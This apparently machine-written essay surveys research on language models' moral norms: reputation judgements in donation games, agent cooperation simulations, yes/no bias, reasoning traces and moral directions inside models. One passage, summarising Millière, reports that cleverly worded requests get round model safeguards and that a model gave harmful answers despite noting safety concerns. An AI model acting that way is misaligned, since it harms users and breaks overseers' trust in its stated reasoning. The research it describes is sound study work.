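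A large *w*₃ alone would not show that the model inferred the rule's function from the records, because the model might treat runoff as dangerous whatever the records show. The experimenter would therefore need a second village with the same rule, explanation and hillside, but no poison. There the rule spread through conformity and punishment, and the records show no link between meals and illness. If *w*₃ is 5 in the first village and 4 in the second, the model learned little from the records and mostly supplied a plausible function itself. If *w*₃ falls from 5 to nearly 0, the model inferred the function from the records.

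The records would have to include a few unusual meals, since striped fish, the river and the poisoned water otherwise always occur together. A statistical program could calculate how much anyone could learn from the records, so that the test doesn't penalise a model for failing to learn something they don't show. People could also take the test, and they might do no better than the model.

This version tests whether a model can work out a function from records in its prompt. Researchers could test whether models acquire functions in training by scattering the same records across thousands of training documents, leaving out the explanation, and asking about the meals afterwards. The model would be in much the same position as one trained on many ethnographies of a people whose taboos nobody has explained.

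## Testing whether a model's norms sustain cooperation

A model can judge individual cases sensibly and still apply a norm that would not sustain cooperation if a whole population followed it. Researchers test for this in two ways. Some extract a norm from a model's answers and simulate a population that follows it. Others have agents that run on the model play against one another and see whether cooperation lasts.

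### Helping people who help others

Many of these tests use the donation game. A donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two players don't meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, someone who gives help once and receives it once gains 4, while someone who receives help once without giving any gains 5, so everyone has a reason to free-ride.

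Reputation can solve this problem. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a record of helping others, so free riders eventually stop receiving help. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) state that free riders do worse when *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. If *b* is five times *c*, donors need to know the record more than a fifth of the time.

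People also need a norm for judging one another. The four below all approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing one. They differ on how to treat someone of bad repute:

| Reputation norm | Donor helps a good person | Donor refuses a good person | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
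| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose Ben has a bad reputation because he refused to help a neighbour in good standing. He asks Ana for help and she refuses. Under image score, Ana now has a bad reputation too. When she needs help, Carlos refuses her because of it, which gives him a bad reputation, and then Diana refuses Carlos. Under simple standing, Ana keeps her good reputation after refusing Ben, so Carlos helps her and the refusals stop spreading.

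Mistakes constantly start such chains. Suppose everyone tries to help good people and refuses bad ones, but 1% of attempts to help fail and the community records the wrong reputation 1% of the time. In the long run, the share of people with a good reputation, *g*, is roughly

*g* = 0.98*g* + *x*(1 − *g*)

The first term covers donors who meet a good person, and the second covers donors who meet a bad one. *x* is the chance that a donor who refuses to help a bad person ends up with a good reputation. Under image score, *x* is 0.01 and only a third of the population is good at any time. Under simple standing, *x* is 0.99 and 98% are good, even though people are equally willing to help in both cases.

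Under simple standing, people who help everybody, including cheats, keep a good reputation and lose only the occasional wasted gift. They can therefore become common, and free riders then exploit them. Stern judging prevents this by giving a bad reputation to anyone who helps someone who already has one.

However, stern judging works only if people agree about who is bad. Suppose Ana thinks well of Ben and helps him, but Carlos thinks badly of Ben. Under stern judging, Carlos now thinks badly of Ana as well, and the disagreement spreads. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for such private opinions. If the error rates are the same 1% and people help only those they think well of, the equations imply that each person ends up thinking well of half the others. A free rider is as likely as anyone else to be thought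 well of, so reputations carry no information. Image score avoids this problem because observers look only at whether the donor helped.

### The reputation norms of 21 models

Pires and colleagues tested which of these norms language models use. They wrote 43,200 short prompts, each describing a person the model had previously considered good or bad and a donor who then helped or refused to help that person. The model had to judge the donor good or bad. The prompts combined five wordings with names from four regions and various requests, such as money for food, giving 10,800 prompts for each column of the table above.

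Of the 21 models, all but Llama 2 7B broadly agreed with the four norms about how to treat a good person. They disagreed about bad ones. Here is how often some of them judged the donor "good":

| Model | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image score |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image score |
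| Phi-4 | 3% | 100% | 53% | Between image score and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image score and shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% | None (nearly everyone is good) |

Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing, and within most families the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing.

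Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who adopt a model's judgements as their own. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people in good standing, and people tend to imitate those who earn more. With *b*/*c* = 5 and public reputations, donors helped in about 96% of interactions under norms near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image score and 24% near shunning. Most models' norms therefore produced cooperation in between half and three quarters of interactions. Only Llama 3.3 70B's norm came close to the maximum. With private reputations, that norm produced almost no cooperation, while norms near image score still produced a moderate amount.

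Cooperation also depends on how a model judges people who refuse to help someone good. GPT-4o's norm is close to simple standing, but the model excused a fifth of these refusals. This leniency let free riders keep receiving help, and cooperation under the norm was low. An assistant that tries to see the best in everyone could weaken a reputation system in the same way without recommending selfishness.

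The percentages measure the models' norms only roughly. When the prompt described a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits, models were much less likely to excuse someone who refused to help a bad person. Changing only the names could shift the judgements by almost 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to call anyone good or bad, especially when the donor had refused to help, so their scores cover only the cases they judged. Declining is reasonable, since the prompts give little information and never explain what the bad person did.

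Pires and colleagues also told four models that their opinions could affect whether people help others, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image score, two of them only slightly. Phi-4's approval of refusals to help a bad person fell from 53% to 48%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 21% to 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell much more, from 70% to 44%.

Image score produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations are public, but more when they are private. The prompt did not specify whether reputations were public or private, so the models' shift towards image score was not clearly a mistake. The shift may also mean only that the models associate cooperation with praising help and blaming refusal. A more informative test would describe a public record of reputations in one version and private opinions in another, then check whether the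 model's judgements were closer to image score in the private version.

### Newer models and groups of three

The newest of these 21 models came out in early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though in a different game. Three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pool, which grows and is split equally among them. If the pool doubles, each player gains 1 when everyone contributes. When one player holds back, that player gains 4/3 and the other two gain 1/3 each.

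Wei and colleagues first worked out mathematically which reputation norms would sustain cooperation in this game. They found 128 that do so even when the pool grows by only 10%. Under all 128, people should contribute when both other players are good, and a good person may withhold when exactly one of them is bad.

They then asked the models to judge contributions and refusals, 50 times for each situation. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models made judgments close to those under image score. They approved of withholding more often when the prompt included the aim of sustaining cooperation while resisting free riders, and a statement that refusing to cooperate can be acceptable. The prompt in the earlier study referred only to cooperation, which may explain why those models approved of withholding less often. But the newer prompt also included part of the answer, so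 the result is weak evidence that the models inferred the purpose of refusing on their own.

The change was also largest when both other players were bad, which matters least because it is rare. Both models mostly approved of withholding in that case, but only occasionally when just one of the others was bad. If 5% of people have a bad reputation, a player meets exactly one bad partner in 9.5% of games (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and two in only 0.25%. Free riding therefore has to be stopped in groups with a single bad member, where the models usually judged that the others should keep contributing. As in the earlier study, the conclusion that this would let free riders in assumes that everyone agrees on who is bad.

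### Ten generations of agents

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had tried the other approach, letting agents develop their own norms. Twelve agents played a version of the donation game in which the recipient gained twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner had given before that. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice and wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each of three models.

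Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little overall. Small initial differences may have determined in which Claude runs cooperation rose. First-generation donors gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two.

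In a second version, agents could spend some of their own resources to destroy some of the recipient's. Having this option helped the Claude agents, which hardly ever used it. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer than they did without the option.

The experiment's result could come from selection for generosity or from a simpler process that evolutionary theorists would call biased mutation, in which newcomers tend to change the advice they inherit in one direction. Suppose a lottery chose the survivors, the first generation gave 50% on average, and every newcomer rewrote the survivors' advice to be 4 points more generous. Because newcomers are half the population, average giving would rise by 2 points per generation and reach 68% by the tenth, even though generosity had helped nobody survive.

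Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility themselves. They noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. There was also some sign of selection, since survival favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run. The design can't show how much each process contributed.

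*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism and shows how to address it. Its agents solved arithmetic problems instead of donating, and a model created new agents by rewriting the instructions of successful ones. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control condition, where chance alone decided which agents dropped out and whose instructions the model rewrote, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The increase in the control condition was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but if it is real, rewriting alone could account for about half of the increase in the market.

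Whether the agents' norms have a function depends partly on why the norms spread. If Claude's agents became generous because Claude tends to write generous strategies, their generosity made them richer but did not spread for that reason.

Another way to avoid the problem is to copy strategies without rewriting them. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Simulated populations then copied whichever attitude earned more. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two. But when two thirds of the population started out aggressive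 and 10% of moves went wrong, the aggressive attitude took over in 52% to 77% of runs, roughly the 67% expected by chance. The same pairs played each other for 1,000 rounds, so the experiment tests retaliation rather than reputation.

### A lake without a payoff table

Agents in these games know the payoffs, and because the games are famous, a model may have read that cooperation works well in the prisoner's dilemma. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could find a useful norm in an unfamiliar situation. To address this, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) hid the payoff rule from their agents.

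Ten villagers fish in a shared lake. Each chooses how much effort to put in, eats a fixed amount, and dies if their savings run out. They can pay to punish one another, and in every round they propose and vote on a community policy in plain language. They see everyone's effort and total savings, but nobody tells them how effort turns into fish or how fast the fish population recovers.

The lake holds at most 300 fish, and the stock grows fastest at 150. If the stock is kept at that level, the villagers can take 45 fish per round indefinitely in the rich version, or 4.5 each. In the harsh version they can take only 15, or 1.5 each. A run ended when the stock collapsed, a villager starved or 50 rounds had passed.

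The seven models did differently in the two lakes:

- DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds in the rich lake, significantly longer than any other model. In the harsh lake it survived longer when the villagers started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations.
- Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds in the rich lake, whatever norms they started with. In the harsh lake they also did better with an altruistic start.
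- The smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 32B and the Llama models, collapsed early in the harsh lake. In the rich lake they often lasted longer with a selfish start, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved.

The differences in the harsh lake are uncertain. Each condition had ten runs, and the only significant difference between individual models was that GPT-4o outlasted Llama 3.3 70B.

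The villagers' policies help explain the results in the rich lake. In Gupta and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's villagers both began by telling everyone to fish at full effort. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had cut this to 0.6 by round 10 and later cautiously raised it to between 0.6 and 0.65. GPT-4o's villagers took until round 30 to reach 0.6, then kept it there. Claude Sonnet 4's villagers agreed very closely about what people should do, yet their society lasted no longer than GPT-4o's, so a group can share a norm that doesn't keep its members alive.

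Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the simulation for three of the models. Villagers who could neither vote nor observe successful neighbours lasted 16 rounds on average. Those who could only learn from neighbours lasted 18, and those who could only vote lasted 27. With selfish starting norms, villages with voting alone lasted 38 rounds, longer than those with both voting and learning. Copying whoever has the most fish can spread overfishing, whereas a vote gives villagers an occasion to think about the lake as a whole. Voting is closer to how the fishermen of Alanya designed their rules than to how payoff-biased learning spreads a norm that nobody understands.

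The hidden payoffs make the test harder, but the scenario of ten people sharing a lake is still familiar from the many accounts of overfishing in the models' training data. A less familiar setting, perhaps one where restraint harmed the resource, would better separate inference from recall.

Telling agents what restraint achieves can also help. Gupta and colleagues describe GovSim, an earlier fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, in which agents cooperated more after reading that the lake would be empty if everyone fished above a certain amount. In the reputation study, Pires and colleagues gave models a related instruction, to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as they did. It failed with Llama 3.1 8B, which began to call almost everyone bad, including people who had helped someone good.

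### Large groups and free riders

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups where nobody has a reputation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who choose a model and an instruction, and who tend to copy users with higher earnings. The table gives the population's eventual welfare, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best:

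| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a common resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and split equally among the group. Someone who contributes 1 unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the users are public-spirited, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and its success will attract imitators. This practically never happens in groups of 64, so there is almost no variation between groups for selection to act on.

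Users asked for the selfish strategies, so the result is mainly about what competition between users would favour. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of agents will need institutions such as reputation systems. The agents in their games were anonymous, so even a model with an excellent reputation norm could not have applied it.

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning makes models more selfish. Gupta and colleagues cite *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Piedrahita and colleagues; according to its subtitle, reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, kept its village alive longest in the rich lake. These results may differ because reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal the game makes salient. A player who reasons carefully will notice that keeping the money pays more in a public goods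 game, but may also notice in the fishing village that everyone is about to starve.

### From simulated populations to human ones

*Why Are We Moral?* (Ziheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers using model agents with different moral dispositions. Over 20 runs, cooperation and mutual help contributed most to survival, and selfish agents did badly. The paper proposes such simulations as a complement to research in evolutionary biology and anthropology, but their results are not necessarily evidence about why human norms exist.

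The models were trained on anthropologists' research about hunters, so if simulated hunters share their meat and prosper, they may be reproducing what that research describes. Ziheng and colleagues got similar results with several different models, but this isn't independent confirmation if the models were trained on much the same text. It would be more informative to change the payoffs so that sharing harmed the camp, and see whether the agents stopped sharing.

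Simulations also differ in how much they leave to the model. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight agents a strategy from Boyd and Richerson's work on punishment, then had them eat out in two groups and split the bill. Punishment sustained cooperation, as the original theory predicts. This shows that agents can carry out a strategy described to them, but not that they would have adopted it themselves.

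The simulation by Pires and colleagues depends least on how agents behave, because it uses the models only to supply the norms. Its result that stern judging beats shunning when reputations are public follows from the payoffs, the error rates and the rule for imitation, so it would hold regardless of where the norms came from. It applies to a human society only to the extent that those assumptions describe that society. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that classic models of indirect reciprocity concentrate on fixed norms and often assume central monitoring. Assuming that reputations are public may be reasonable for a camp of 20 people who gossip every evening, but not for a city.

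Even where the assumptions hold, the simulation measures an effect of each norm but doesn't show that this effect is the norm's function. Strategies compete in the simulation while the norm stays fixed, so no norm can spread because of the cooperation it produces. Only historical or ethnographic evidence could show that a norm spread for that reason in a human society.

These doubts matter less when the aim is to test a model. Suppose a company wants a model to rate the buyers and sellers in an online marketplace. To find out whether the ratings would let cheats prosper, the company needs to know how much each trade is worth, who can see the ratings and whether people act on them. It can simulate all of these before customers rely on the ratings, without knowing how human reputation norms evolved.

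## Telling moral reasoning from rehearsed justification

A model may correctly explain that sharing meat protects hunters against bad luck, yet give advice unrelated to that explanation. Its training text is full of justifications for norms, and it can reproduce a suitable one regardless of what led to its verdict. To find out whether a reason affects the verdict, researchers have to change the case or the question and see whether the verdict changes.

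### Asking the same question differently

A verdict that rests on reasons should stay the same when the question is reworded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When action conflicted with a moral rule or served the greater good, the models favoured inaction more often than people did. In a second experiment with 474 people, most models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

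According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the study's last experiment compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version with only pretraining had neither, which suggests that post-training introduced them.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and your friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will intervene. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who opposes killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times means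 not acting in either version, which leaves the deer alive in the first and lets the friend kill it in the second.

| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Coin flips would give consistent answers half the time, so the smaller Gemma model did worse than chance. But the cases were unusually hard because Lee and colleagues had kept only scenarios on which a model reached opposite conclusions when told to reason from different ethical theories. The eight models they tested answered "no" twice in about 30% of these pairs, but in only about 12% of a sample of the rest.

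Answering "no" twice can also be defensible, because you might think it wrong both to order the deer's death and to overrule a friend who has decided on it. "No" was also always the answer that meant not acting, so a model biased towards the word "no" would appear to be biased against acting. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards "no", whether the word meant agreement or disagreement.

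Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to separate such pulls from a model's view. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Let *p*₁ be the chance that it supports the action when support means saying "yes" (0.3), and *p*₂ the chance when support means saying "no" (0.9). Then

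pull towards "yes" = *p*₁ − *p*₂ = −0.6

view of the action = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 = 0.2

The model mildly favours the action but is strongly drawn to "no". Either question alone would give the wrong impression.

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, varying the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring whichever option was second. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It tended to approve when asked if it approved and oppose when asked if it opposed. More reasoning reduced this bias to 0.22.

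The models' underlying judgements were steadier. When they answered in their own words, they committed to a decision 97.5% of the time, and their decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87). Some apparent failures of moral reasoning are therefore artefacts of forcing models to answer in one word. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" strongly affected models' judgements. But Huang never changed the dilemmas themselves, so the preference for inaction might remain in free text. Running the deer scenarios with free-text answers would show whether it does.

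### Taking the reason away

A model could give the same verdict however the question is worded, even if its stated reason had no effect on that verdict. Suppose its answer is that a hunter should share because the meat will spoil. Researchers can then give every household in the scenario a freezer and ask again in a new conversation. If the advice stays the same, spoilage may not have been what produced it. The experiment on cannonballing into a pool made a similar change, but the experimenters supplied the reason. Using the model's own reason tests its explanation more directly.

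Models also change their verdicts over trivial details, so the test needs a comparison. Suppose removing the stated reason reverses 50% of a model's verdicts, and changing an irrelevant detail, such as the hunter's name, reverses 15%. The stated reasons then account for about 35 percentage points. If the irrelevant changes reversed 45%, the reasons would account for only about 5.

Lee and colleagues' attempts to reduce the preference for inaction provide some evidence about whether models use the principles they state. On average, models answered "no" twice less often when they first stated a general principle and then applied it. They did so more often when they gave a tentative answer, argued against it and answered again. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which starts by choosing inaction may use its later reasoning to rationalise that choice. (Asking models to imagine the reversed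 scenario before answering also made matters worse, which this explanation fits less well.)

Models sometimes stated a principle but still answered "no" to both versions of a question, or "yes" to both, when the same answer meant opposite actions. The principle "end needless suffering" can't support leaving the deer in pain in one version and letting the friend kill it in the other.

A model that keeps its verdict when one reason is removed may still be reasoning, because a norm can have several good reasons behind it. A hunter with a freezer no longer has to share meat before it spoils, but he might still owe his neighbours for the meat they gave him last month. Researchers should therefore ask the model for all its reasons, then remove them one at a time and finally all together.

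### People who run out of reasons

People can fail this test too. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Many students said this was wrong and cited dangers the story had ruled out, such as birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, many kept their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

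Royzman, Kim and Leeman disputed this in 2015. They found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, which gave them a reason the interviewer had overlooked. Others regarded the wrongness of incest as a reason in itself. Once Royzman and colleagues allowed for both, they found very little dumbfounding. A model might likewise treat harm as possible in a scenario that rules it out, so researchers should check for this before concluding that it ignored the new facts.

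It can also be sensible to keep a norm after one's reason for it fails. If a mother on Yasawa Island learned that her explanation for the fish taboos was mistaken and started eating shark, she would be acting more consistently with her reasons, but her baby would be less protected. Removing a model's reason can therefore show whether its verdict depends on that reason, but not whether the verdict ought to change.

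### Reasons that suit the listener

In 2023 Gabriel Simmons described moral mimicry, in which models wrote moral justifications that matched a political identity. A model might defend keeping a promise by appealing to loyalty when writing for a conservative and to not hurting people when writing for a liberal.

Later tests explicitly require this flexibility. *MoReBench* (2025), which tests moral reasoning using marking criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, includes 150 scenarios in which models must argue from one of five ethical theories. On average, models scored 66% when arguing from Kant's theory of duty and 65% from Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 57% from a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreements. Individual models' scores on this last theory ranged from 27% to 72%. A model that can argue competently from several incompatible theories can probably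 find an argument for most verdicts, so a good argument for a verdict is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) treat this kind of flexibility as desirable, because reasonable people hold different moral views and may want advice that respects them. Only 13 of the 69 evaluations of models' moral competence they surveyed tested this flexibility.

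A speaker can honestly choose different reasons for different listeners. A doctor gives a child and a colleague different explanations for the same treatment, and both can be true. To tell whether a model is doing something similar, researchers could combine this test with the previous one. If the model tells a conservative user to keep the promise out of loyalty, researchers can separately test two changes, one that removes loyalty from the story and one that alters only the user's politics. If the verdict stays the same after the first change but shifts after the second, it depends more on the listener than on the reason.

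### Better reasoning and better conduct

The main part of *MoReBench* has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 scoring criteria. Fifty-three experts wrote the criteria and weighted each from −3, for a serious fault, to 3, for an essential point. Another model then scored the tested models' reasoning traces, the text they write before answering, against these criteria. On average, the traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other.

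Models with better traces did not clearly give better answers. The correlation between trace scores and answer scores was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and chance alone could plausibly have produced the corrected figure (*p* = 0.08). Even a correlation of 0.47 would mean that trace scores accounted for only about 22% of the variation in answer scores (0.47²).

The traces are also an incomplete record. For closed models, they are usually summaries. Length also affects the scores, because a longer trace has more chances to mention what the graders are looking for. Before the correction for length, a smaller model outscored the largest one in several model families. *MoReBench* suggests that large models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

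All these scores are based on text, so none of them shows how a model behaves when it has to act. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality much better than they act on it. They found that 48% of the evaluations they reviewed required justifications and 41% tested whether verdicts were consistent. Nearly all supplied a scenario with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Only one required the model to find those facts in a raw stream of information, as an agent running a camp's food supply would have to.

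A better test would score the same models on both explanation and conduct. Researchers could grade each model's explanation of why a reputation norm should excuse someone who refuses to help a cheat, then have the model play the donation game and check whether it excuses such people. If, across many models, those that explained the norm better also applied it better, the explanations would be useful evidence of conduct.

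Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, propose a related change in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Suppose two models recommend the same patients for organ transplants, but one responds to medical need and the other to how sympathetically the notes describe the patient. They perform equally well until a needy patient arrives with a curt set of notes. (Organ allocation is also the example that UAB, the university of one of the paper's authors, uses to explain why the distinction matters.)

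### Moral categories inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model for the basis of a verdict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers gave 14 open models about 200 short scenarios for each foundation. For each foundation, they averaged a model's internal activations across its scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, such as a "loyalty" direction.

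They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along that direction than posts about ordinary social conventions. They did, and the same test succeeded for all five foundations in all seven models that had only been pretrained. Post-training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others, but did not create them. The scores of moral and conventional posts overlapped a lot, though, and the clearest separation was 0.71 standard deviations. At that separation, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen moral post would score higher than a randomly chosen conventional one about 69% of the time.

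Yu and colleagues also pushed the models' internal numbers along each direction while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell steadily with the size of the push. Answers about politics and general values shifted too. The directions therefore influence what a model writes. Yu and colleagues did not test whether they influence what a model does when carrying out a task.

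A norm's category of concern is also different from its function. A model might represent the Fijian taboo on shark as a matter of sanctity, because it forbids a food, or of care, because it concerns babies. Neither category includes the fact that toxins build up in large predators. A model could classify every taboo on the island correctly without representing which ones prevent poisoning.

Researchers looking for a function would need to find where a model represents the facts that the function depends on. They could then run the freezer test inside the model, for example by altering its representation of whether meat keeps and checking whether its advice about sharing changes while its advice about borrowing tools stays the same.

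### Dispositions without deliberation

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, doubts that such tests would find much reasoning about norms. He argues that post-training teaches models separate dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless, but not how to weigh them when they conflict. The model then follows whichever norm the prompt makes most prominent, so a cleverly worded request can get round its safeguards.

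People can do better because they can stop and think. If keeping a promise would stop you from preventing a serious accident, you can judge that preventing the accident matters more without giving up on promises in general. According to Millière, genuine deliberation requires noticing the conflict, judging how much each norm matters in the case, settling the conflict on principle, and acting on the result. Models that write out their reasoning can fail at the last step. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace sometimes included a safety concern, but the model still gave the harmful answer.

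Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about simple inferences, such as that if people are obliged to do something, they are also permitted to do it. Cheung and colleagues concluded that chatbot training gave Llama 3.1 its biases. If so, this kind of post-training can make a model's verdicts less coherent.

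The best reply is that models can deliberate but don't do so reliably. Stating a principle first made their answers more consistent, which suggests that principles can affect the verdict. Training GPT-4o on people's explanations in a single scenario also made its exceptions more like people's in quite different scenarios, so post-training can apparently add more than narrow habits. Millière partly accepts this and sees promise in an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies before answering. The method made OpenAI's o1 model less likely both to allow harmful requests and to refuse legitimate ones, but 28% of attacks in one demanding test still succeeded against it.

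Attacks show how a model behaves when someone is trying to confuse it, and Millière acknowledges that people fall for manipulation too, especially when rushed. Attacks reveal less about how models handle ordinary conflicts, such as whether a hunter who promised meat to a guest should first feed a hungry neighbour. The evidence also comes from models of early 2025. It is stronger evidence that a model's stated concerns can fail to control its conduct than that models cannot weigh norms.

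### Explaining real and invented customs

Asking a model to explain customs that don't exist would show how readily it makes up explanations. In the experiment where newcomers had to learn a community's writing rules, one module invented purposes for the symbols it saw.

A fuller test would mix documented customs, such as cooking maize with ash or lime, which frees a vitamin, with invented ones, such as tying a blue thread round the pot, which does nothing to the food. Researchers would describe both kinds in the same style, attribute them to peoples with unfamiliar names, and ask the model what effect, if any, each custom has. They should not give credit for answers that would fit any custom.

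Suppose half of the customs have a practical function and the other half are invented. If the model confidently gives a practical explanation for 90% of the functional customs and 80% of the invented ones, only 53% of its explanations are for customs that have a function (0.9/1.7). Such an explanation would barely help someone decide whether to abolish a custom. If the model explained only 20% of the invented customs, the 53% would rise to 82% (0.9/1.1).

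The model could still do well by recognising the documented customs. Some versions should therefore keep a real custom but remove the conditions that make it useful. For example, a version could describe people who cook maize with lime but eat it only at festivals and get plenty of niacin from other food. A model that recites the textbook explanation will warn them about niacin deficiency, while one that uses the explanation will say the lime hardly matters for their health. Researchers could then ask what the cooks should do when the lime runs out, and check whether the advice agrees with the explanation.

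People should take the same test, because they may be just as quick to find a use for the blue thread. The students in Haidt's study looked for practical harms in a story written to contain none.

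## What happens to norms as they pass from model to model and back to people

A model that explains a taboo may have learned about it from a web page that another model wrote, and that page may summarise an ethnography. People who read the explanation may then repeat it to others. Transmission fidelity is how much of a norm stays the same when it passes from one learner to the next. If the norm's conditions and reasons are lost along the way, the last person in the chain may be able to state the norm correctly without knowing when to apply it.

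### The telephone game

Psychologists measure such losses with transmission chains. One participant reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and so on, while researchers track which details survive. Chains of people tend to keep negative, social and stereotypical details, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*.

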